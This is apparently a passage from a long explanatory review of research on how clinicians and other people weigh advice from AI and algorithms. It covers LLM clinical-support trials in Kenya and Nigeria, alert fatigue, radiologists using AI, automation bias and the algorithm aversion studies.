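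Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had caused harm. In three cases, the tool had generated advice that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the officer had seen and followed it. One involved an infant with low oxygen who died early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

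### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how nearly the same tool affected patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

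Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0 percent without it (94 of 4,654). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

The two results point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If some clinics have sicker patients, the group with more of its patients there will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

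Suppose treatment at one clinic fails for 4 percent of patients without the tool and 3 percent with it, while at another clinic the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Officers with the tool see 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 200 at the second, and treatment fails for 31 of them. Officers without it see 200 patients at the first and 1,000 at the second, and treatment fails for 18. The overall failure rate is higher with the tool, at 2.6 percent compared with 1.5 percent, even though the tool reduced failures at both clinics.

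The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The estimates favor the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That decrease is in the adjusted odds, and the actual count of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

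As in 2025, the notes improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated officers with the tool higher on their diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of notes. But the specific practices that the researchers checked hardly changed. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76 percent of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79 percent when they didn't, and they used antibiotics correctly about as often with it as without it. The tool also didn't clearly change how they prescribed malaria drugs or how often they diagnosed malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

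### How officers responded to serious alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92 percent of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. A red alert appears only when the tool objects to what the officer has entered, so these figures are closer to a switch rate than to an agreement rate. Agweyu and colleagues also give counts for each quality of advice, which show how well officers chose which advice to follow.

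| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 26% | 47% | 26% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| Neutral | 40 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 21% | 38% | 40% |

Officers rejected 40 percent of the unsafe or inappropriate advice and 22 percent of the safe advice, so they were somewhat selective. But they fully followed each kind only about one time in five. The panel thought that 72 percent of the officers' responses were not clinically justified, including most of those that followed the advice only partly. Because so little of the advice was bad, officers had much more to gain by following more of it than by choosing more carefully.

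### A second opinion in Kano

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan of tests and treatment. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's plans from before and after the advice without being told which was which.

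This design records the unaided decision, but it can't measure patient outcomes, because nobody received the care the health workers planned. The closest substitutes are laboratory test results and the judgment of a physician who had examined the patient.

After seeing the model's advice, health workers changed the tests they ordered for 33 percent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 percent and the prescriptions for 54 percent. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits. Physicians who reviewed the plans saw little improvement. They found an error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine (by 2.5 percentage points) but included more tests that the physicians considered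 useless. The physicians also judged slightly fewer of the revised plans to be among the most harmful, though the evidence for this is weak.

The laboratory results were not encouraging either. Of the patients the researchers could assess for anemia, 49 had it. Health workers planned to test 4 of these 49 before the advice and 5 after it, although they added 27 anemia tests in total. The advice did lead them to order fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. The advice did not significantly increase the share of patients with these conditions who would have received the right treatment.

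The model recommended almost four changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each change would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. It classed 53 percent as bringing the plans closer, 35 percent as moving them further apart and 12 percent as unclear. Health workers followed 34 percent of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58 percent brought the plans closer, only slightly more than the 53 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

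Dividing the number they followed by the number they received gives a more varied picture.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed, if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

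Health workers were fairly good at judging recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients. Their overall result looks worse partly because many of the useful recommendations were about the patient's history or examination, and they seldom followed those.

These figures depend on GPT-5's classifications and on treating the physician's plan as correct, which it sometimes wasn't. For example, the physicians also ordered tests for only 4 of the 49 patients with anemia. A recommendation to test one of the other 45 would have counted as a change for the worse.

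### Explanations for the missing outcome gains

The main reason the Kenyan trial found no clear benefit is probably that treatment failures were rare. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 percent. If clinical errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13 percent of those errors, as it did with treatment errors in 2025, failures would fall only from 2.0 to about 1.75 percent. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting that drop would take almost 140,000 patients, which is close to the figure of about 139,000 that Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gave NPR for detecting a meaningful difference. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the 2025 study, but it doesn't show that fewer errors in the notes lead to healthier patients either.

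The same explanation doesn't work for Nigeria, where errors were common and the researchers compared two plans for the same patient. A 13 percent relative reduction would have lowered the physicians' error rate by about 8 percentage points, but the margin of error in Abaluck and colleagues' estimate rules out a drop of more than about 4.

The tool's effect in the Kenyan trial may have been weaker because officers fully followed only a fifth of the serious alerts. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial also had no incentives to promote uptake. Visits in the 2025 study took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, partly because officers spent time responding to its comments. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, which might mean that officers engaged with the advice less. But nobody has compared the outcomes of patients whose officers followed the alerts with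 those of similar patients whose officers didn't.

Learning could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers assigned to work without the tool had probably just been using it. If they remembered what they had learned from the alerts, their patients would still have benefited, and the tool would have looked less useful than it was.

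Following the advice more often would have helped the Nigerian plans less, because the advice was of mixed value. Recommendations on prescriptions brought the plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they moved it away, and those on laboratory tests moved it away more often than closer. The Kenyan panel's rating of 92 percent is not directly comparable, because it measured whether the advice was safe and appropriate, not whether it was useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time.

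The model might also give poor advice because the health worker's notes leave out important facts. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the physician's and generated the advice again. Recommendations about tests improved somewhat, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. So missing information was a small part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes were incomplete too.

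An alert can sometimes prompt a health worker to find missing information. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold, until AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate and suggested that she check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The Nigerian health workers seldom followed this kind of recommendation, so they may have missed the benefit of some of the most useful advice.

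Finally, better notes may make care seem to have improved more than it did. In Kenya, the physicians who judged the officers' diagnoses and treatment saw only the written record, and the trial's software let officers copy suggestions into it. Abaluck and colleagues could check how much this matters, because academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 patients in their study. These reviewers found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and that share fell by 16 percentage points after the advice. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The researchers had picked these patients because the examining physicians' harm ratings were high or changed sharply, so the gap may be smaller among the rest.

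The reviewers may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which the model often recommended treating. The reviewers valued this advice more than the examining physicians did, perhaps because the reviewers knew more about the long-term risks. The examining physicians may have doubted that the patient would keep taking the medicine, or may have cared more about the complaint that had brought the patient in. In their instructions to the model, the clinics classed high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of serious heart trouble. If the reviewers were right, the benefit would be fewer strokes and heart attacks years later, which a 14-day trial could not detect. In the Kenyan trial, however, officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it.

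## Hospital doctors, alerts and diagnostic AI

The Nairobi clinics made their red alerts less sensitive so that staff would keep reading them. Hospitals have the same problem with medication alerts, which prescribing software shows when an order might interact with another drug, exceed a safe dose or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors dismiss most of them. But in experiments with diagnostic AI, doctors have also abandoned correct judgments to follow the AI's wrong advice.

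### Medication alerts

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review of decision support software, reports a median override rate of 87 percent for drug interaction warnings, with rates ranging from 49 to 96 percent across health systems. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) also found high override rates in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, but they found no consistent way of measuring the "alert fatigue" that people blame for them.

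Many of these overrides are probably correct. At one large teaching hospital described in the first review, staff received 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. A doctor who overrode 42 of the 48 alerts, or 87 percent, could still have followed all four, while one who overrode the same number at random would miss three or four of them.

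A large number of alerts makes the second kind of doctor more likely. The review cites research in which doctors paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose, though complicated patients may explain part of this, since they trigger more alerts and leave less time to read them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the true alerts as well. The teaching hospital withdrew its system and brought back a more selective one with 75 percent fewer alerts, and acceptance improved. If the new version kept every important alert, about a third of its alerts would have been important, up from one in twelve.

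Doctors treat rarer, more specific alerts differently. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. The rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing alert fatigue.

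The doctors accepted only 40 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and, judging from the published counts, 96 percent of the rest. Past tolerance of a drug is some reason to prescribe it again, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe. The software could have used that history too, since it was in the records. O'Sullivan and colleagues list tailoring alerts to the patient in this way among the common remedies for alert fatigue, along with dropping the less serious warnings.

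### Radiologists with an AI better than most of them

A doctor who ignores a trivial drug warning loses little. The loss should be greater when the advice is usually better than the doctor's own judgment, which was the situation that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, created for 227 professional radiologists. (They first released the study in July 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026.)

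The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For each condition, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most participants read different patients' X-rays under each of the four combinations. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A third group of 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

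Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. On its own it was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they could see its predictions, their probabilities were 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took slightly longer. Access to the patient's clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 percent.

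The AI's average effect was close to zero because its benefits and harms canceled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when the probability it gave was intermediate. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

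### Two mistakes in combining evidence

An ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would not get worse with more information, because she could always disregard it. To estimate what such a reasoner would have concluded, Agarwal and colleagues trained a model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They then compared its answers with what the same radiologist reported after seeing the AI, using the formula

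log odds with the AI = b × evidence added by the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

where the odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1. The best estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 and 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own reading nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

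The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 40 percent. The AI's prediction is 30 percent, three times the usual rate. If the AI had separate evidence, the two together would justify a probability of 72 percent. But if its prediction was based only on the shadow, the radiologist has already counted that evidence and should stay at 40 percent. With the estimated weights, she would raise her estimate to about 50 percent.

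In this example, underweighting the AI reduces the error from double-counting. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would move her estimate from 50 toward 72 percent, further from the right answer. Before giving the AI more weight, she would need to learn how much of its evidence she already has.

The results fit this account. In the quarter of cases where treating the AI as independent should move a radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other three quarters, it raised the error by 0.03 to 0.04, which was enough to cancel the gain.

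Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly handle separate cases. Software would use the AI's prediction to send each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist, who usually wouldn't see the prediction. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. If missing a condition is serious enough, it is best to send about half of the cases to radiologists. If radiologists made ideal use of the predictions, it would be best for them to work with the AI on many more cases.

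This division depends on the people and the software. The AI couldn't read the clinical history, and radiologists would have less to add to a system that could. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only cases that were hard for the AI. And 48 percent of the participants improved with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who improved, but a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

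### Wrong advice about heart sounds

Radiologists can also follow an AI too closely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. These radiologists saw a single suggested category, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw probabilities. A category doesn't show how uncertain a suggestion is, which may be one reason the results were so different.

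An AI that is accurate at first can also become less accurate, for example because of a software fault or a change in the kinds of patients it is used on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The instructions said that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90 percent in the first ten recordings and 60, 50 and 0 percent in the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong.

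Participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. At the start, they would have done better by copying the AI. By the end, every recommendation was wrong, and since there were only two possible answers, participants must have accepted 42 percent of the recommendations. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, though 18 said so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

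A common proposal for preventing this is to make doctors judge the case before they see the AI's answer. Half of the participants did so and could then revise their judgment. This didn't protect them, as they got 52 percent of the last ten recordings right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the proposal.

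The accuracy of participants' first judgments did not fall significantly over the experiment, but participants became less confident in them, and this confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who had heard about the 96 percent accuracy doubted themselves when the AI disagreed. Such self-doubt can lead doctors to abandon opinions they formed independently.

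Other studies in which people judged first found both kinds of mistake. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Correct advice turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 8 percent of cases, but in another 16 percent the doctors disregarded correct advice and ended up wrong. These results don't show whether judging first helped, because they include no comparison with people who saw the advice first.

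### Evidence that could have exposed the error

The heart-sound experiment gave doctors few ways to check the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which participants saw whether each patient recovered after they made a treatment decision. The 223 participants, who said they were doctors, each saw 60 fictional patients and decided whether to give each one a fictional drug. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless.

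| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated, "high sensitivity" label | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "low sensitivity" label | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" label | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" label | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
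| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors treated patients with the "high sensitivity" label more often and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the first experiment, following the labels also produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65 percent of patients with the "high sensitivity" label would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, only because more of them got a drug that worked. To find the error, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among only treated patients or only untreated ones.

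In the second experiment, the doctors also believed that a useless drug worked. The AI's labels explain only part of this belief, because the doctors rated the drug at 47 even for patients labelled "low sensitivity". The labels account for the difference of about 20 points between the two groups.

Following the labels was partly reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that doctors may have deferred to it as they would to an established protocol. These reasons justify how the doctors treated the first few patients better than how they rated the drug after seeing all 60.

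### Correct estimates overturned by the AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how often advice leads specialists to abandon a correct judgment. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

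In 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts crossed the decision threshold to agree with it 67 times. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 new ones (7 percent of all estimates). Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average. If the true value is 30 percent, an expert who moves from 60 to 35 percent becomes much more accurate without changing the decision, while a small move from 27 to 23 percent crosses the threshold and makes the decision wrong.

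The 7 percent figure could understate or overstate how often wrong advice from the AI swayed experts who were right. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so experts must have given in more than 7 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. But no group repeated the task without the AI. Experts often disagree about tumor percentages, and some of the 38 might have changed the second time anyway.

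Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts who had more experience, or were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. A count of accepted recommendations would leave out much of this influence. For example, an expert who first estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 20 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved halfway toward the AI's answer without accepting it.

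### Sepsis treatments close to the recommended one

The same can happen when doctors choose a treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied 228 American critical care physicians treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician considered up to six difficult cases and chose for each among 14 to 16 plans, which varied in the amount of fluid and the use of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand.

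Physicians who saw a single recommended plan chose one of the best-rated plans in 56 percent of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so in 32 percent. Physicians without advice did so in 47 percent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Two less direct kinds of advice, which Sivaraman and colleagues had expected to encourage independent thinking, did no better. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a best-rated plan 48 percent of the time, and those who saw options to avoid did so 43 percent of the time.

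With the single recommendation, physicians chose exactly that plan in 27 percent of decisions, compared with 8 percent without advice. They were about equally likely to do this whether the advice was good or poor, but the share choosing a neighboring plan, one step away in either fluids or vasopressors, did differ. When the advice was poor, this share rose from 26 to 39 percent, and the neighboring plans were much better than those further away. Counting only exact matches would miss those 13 points of influence. However, a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven, and across all cases the share choosing a neighboring plan did not change.

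Sivaraman and colleagues argue that physicians recognized weak advice and adapted it. But physicians may instead have moved one step toward the recommendation regardless of its quality. When the advice was good, nearly half of the physicians who didn't see it chose a plan next to the recommended one, so one step would often have led to the recommended plan. When the advice was poor, more of the physicians who didn't see it chose plans further away, and one step would have brought them only to a plan next to the recommended one. With six cases, the best plans may also have been so close to the poor recommendations by chance.

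The physicians' comments slightly support the idea that they reconsidered the case. Seven of the 158 who wrote comments said the AI had made them think harder or look at the patient again, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One of them felt that "someone else was watching over me".

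## Laboratory experiments on why people follow or reject algorithms

In the hospital experiments, doctors both ignored good advice and followed bad advice. Psychologists have long been interested in why people ignore good advice. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judgment in predicting outcomes such as grades and parole violations, and concluded that the formulas predicted better. Experts often refused to believe such results. For decades, most writing about this resistance relied on anecdotes.

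### Losing confidence after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments that tested whether people reject algorithms because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In the first, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They used application data to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students would determine their pay. Before choosing, some saw how the model did on 15 practice cases, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

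The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the business school task, and almost twice as large in a task that involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. Across the experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's. Even the 610 for whom the model did better tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen its results. Seeing a person's larger errors did not put participants off the person in the same way.

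Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest experiment, people in the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only about 6 right. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, still far too many. Their mistake was to switch to an even worse forecaster. Seeing the results could also have a fairly small effect on people's choices. Among people in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63 percent chose it if they hadn't seen its results and 55 percent if they had.

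### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a math test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32 percent chose to use it. The share rose to 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 percent when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions.

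People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't adjust it. About 70 percent chose it when they could adjust its predictions, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Those allowed 2 percentiles changed the predictions by an average of 1.3.

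Letting people adjust the model improved accuracy by getting them to use it, while the adjustments themselves made little difference. In a third experiment, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who chose to use it unchanged and 24.5 for those who relied on their own predictions.

People also want to be able to adjust advice from other people. In another experiment, letting participants make small adjustments to the forecasts raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who chose another person's from 21 to 41 percent.

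### Weight on advice

Choosing between two forecasters is all or nothing, but people often move only part of the way toward advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far they move:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163, and gives a final answer of 152. The person moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, and so gave the advice a weight of 45 percent. The weight is zero if the person ignores the advice and 100 percent if they adopt it fully.

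Logg and colleagues gave 202 people this task. Everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was almost exactly right. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45 percent when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30 percent when it was labeled as coming from other people. Both labels were true, because the advice was the average of 415 people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

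The results were similar when participants predicted how high songs would rank on the Billboard chart (37 percent for the algorithm, 21 percent for people) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (38 and 26 percent). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to guess the results of the dating experiment. On average, these researchers expected participants to give less weight to the algorithm than to people.

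### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

These findings seem to contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, but the two groups of researchers gave people different information and different alternatives.

| Choice | Information about the model's accuracy | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant's estimate or the model's (Logg and colleagues) | None | 88% |
| Own estimate or the model's (Logg and colleagues) | None | 66% |
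| Own predictions or the model's, with no adjustments (Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory) | Average error | 32% |
| Own predictions or the model's, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles (Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory) | Average error | 76% |

The first two rows come from the airline task and the others from the math test, so the two studies can be compared only roughly. But Logg and colleagues' participants had no evidence of the algorithm's errors. Before seeing any errors, people in the 2015 experiments also tended to be more confident in the model than in human forecasters.

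Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the airline task, participants were equally confident in the model whether the alternative was their own estimate or a stranger's, but they were more confident in themselves than in the stranger. Apparent distrust of algorithms can therefore be overconfidence. One of the 2015 experiments supports this. Some participants earned money for predictions within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to be within 5. Those with the easier target chose the model less often because they were more confident in themselves, not because they were less confident in the model.

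Experts may be especially reluctant to take advice from any source. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on a weight estimate and three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's. However, that comparison rests on three events. One of them happened although the advice had put its chance at 12 percent, and ignoring advice is reasonable if it is often that far off.

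The type of task also matters. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people choosing books, films and jokes relied more on friends than on software. The song and dating tasks also involved taste, but they asked participants to predict other people's tastes, and such predictions can be right or wrong.

The same person can show both appreciation and aversion, because researchers define them by different standards. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one random participant's guess and the algorithm's advice as based on the guesses of 314 participants. The best weight for one stranger's guess is about 50 percent, because there is no reason to think it better or worse than one's own. For an average of 314 guesses, the best weight is nearly 100 percent, because one more guess adds almost nothing. Participants gave the person's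 advice a weight of 24 percent and the algorithm's 34 percent. They showed appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also showed aversion, because the weight they gave the algorithm fell further below the best weight.

Darrah, Cheung and colleagues likewise report, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, that people showed appreciation rather than aversion when advice came from an algorithm or from an algorithm and a person combined.

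### Averaging without asking who knows more

People can also misuse an algorithm without having any feelings about machines. Boston's restaurant inspectors, for instance, skipped an algorithm's picks without knowing that an algorithm had made them. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suggest that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give each the same weight every time:

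final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

The weight w should depend on whether the person knows something the algorithm doesn't. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 lamps, and the manager predicts 140 of each. The manager is right about umbrellas because they know that a festival will raise sales, but they have no extra information about lamps, and the algorithm's prediction of 100 is correct. A manager who gives both predictions equal weight will order 120 of each, which is 20 too few umbrellas and 20 too many lamps.

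Telling this manager to trust the algorithm more would not help. With a weight of 75 percent on the algorithm, the order would be 110 of each, which is 30 too few umbrellas and 10 too many lamps. The two errors add up to 40 for any weight applied to both products. The manager can do better only by following the algorithm on lamps and overriding it on umbrellas.

In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions the same weight regardless of what else they know. Participants predicted demand for 20 products. They tended toward a constant weight, which raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none. These two mistakes can cancel out, so someone counting overrides could miss the problem completely.

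In a second experiment, participants learned which information the algorithm used, but not how it used that information. This helped them judge when to depart from its predictions, and their errors fell by 25 percent. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34 percent. Radiologists who give an AI too little weight may need similar help.

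### Learning only from some cases

People might eventually work out how far to trust an algorithm if they saw the right answer after each decision. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw it after every practice case, but at work people often learn the answer only if they act.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A decision-maker supervises a machine through a long series of decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and updates her opinion of the machine as she learns whether it was right. But she checks its advice only when her final decision is to act. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

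Suppose a doctor doubts a machine's advice on faint spots and rejects all ten biopsies it recommends, six of which would have found cancer. She gets no results that could change her mind. Unjustified trust can last in the same way. If the machine advises against a biopsy and she agrees, she won't find out about a cancer it missed, at least until the patient becomes ill.

In the model, the doctor may never settle the question, and may keep overruling the machine regularly without ever ignoring it completely. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that it is better than she is. Either can happen even if she doesn't dislike machines and reasons well about the results she sees.

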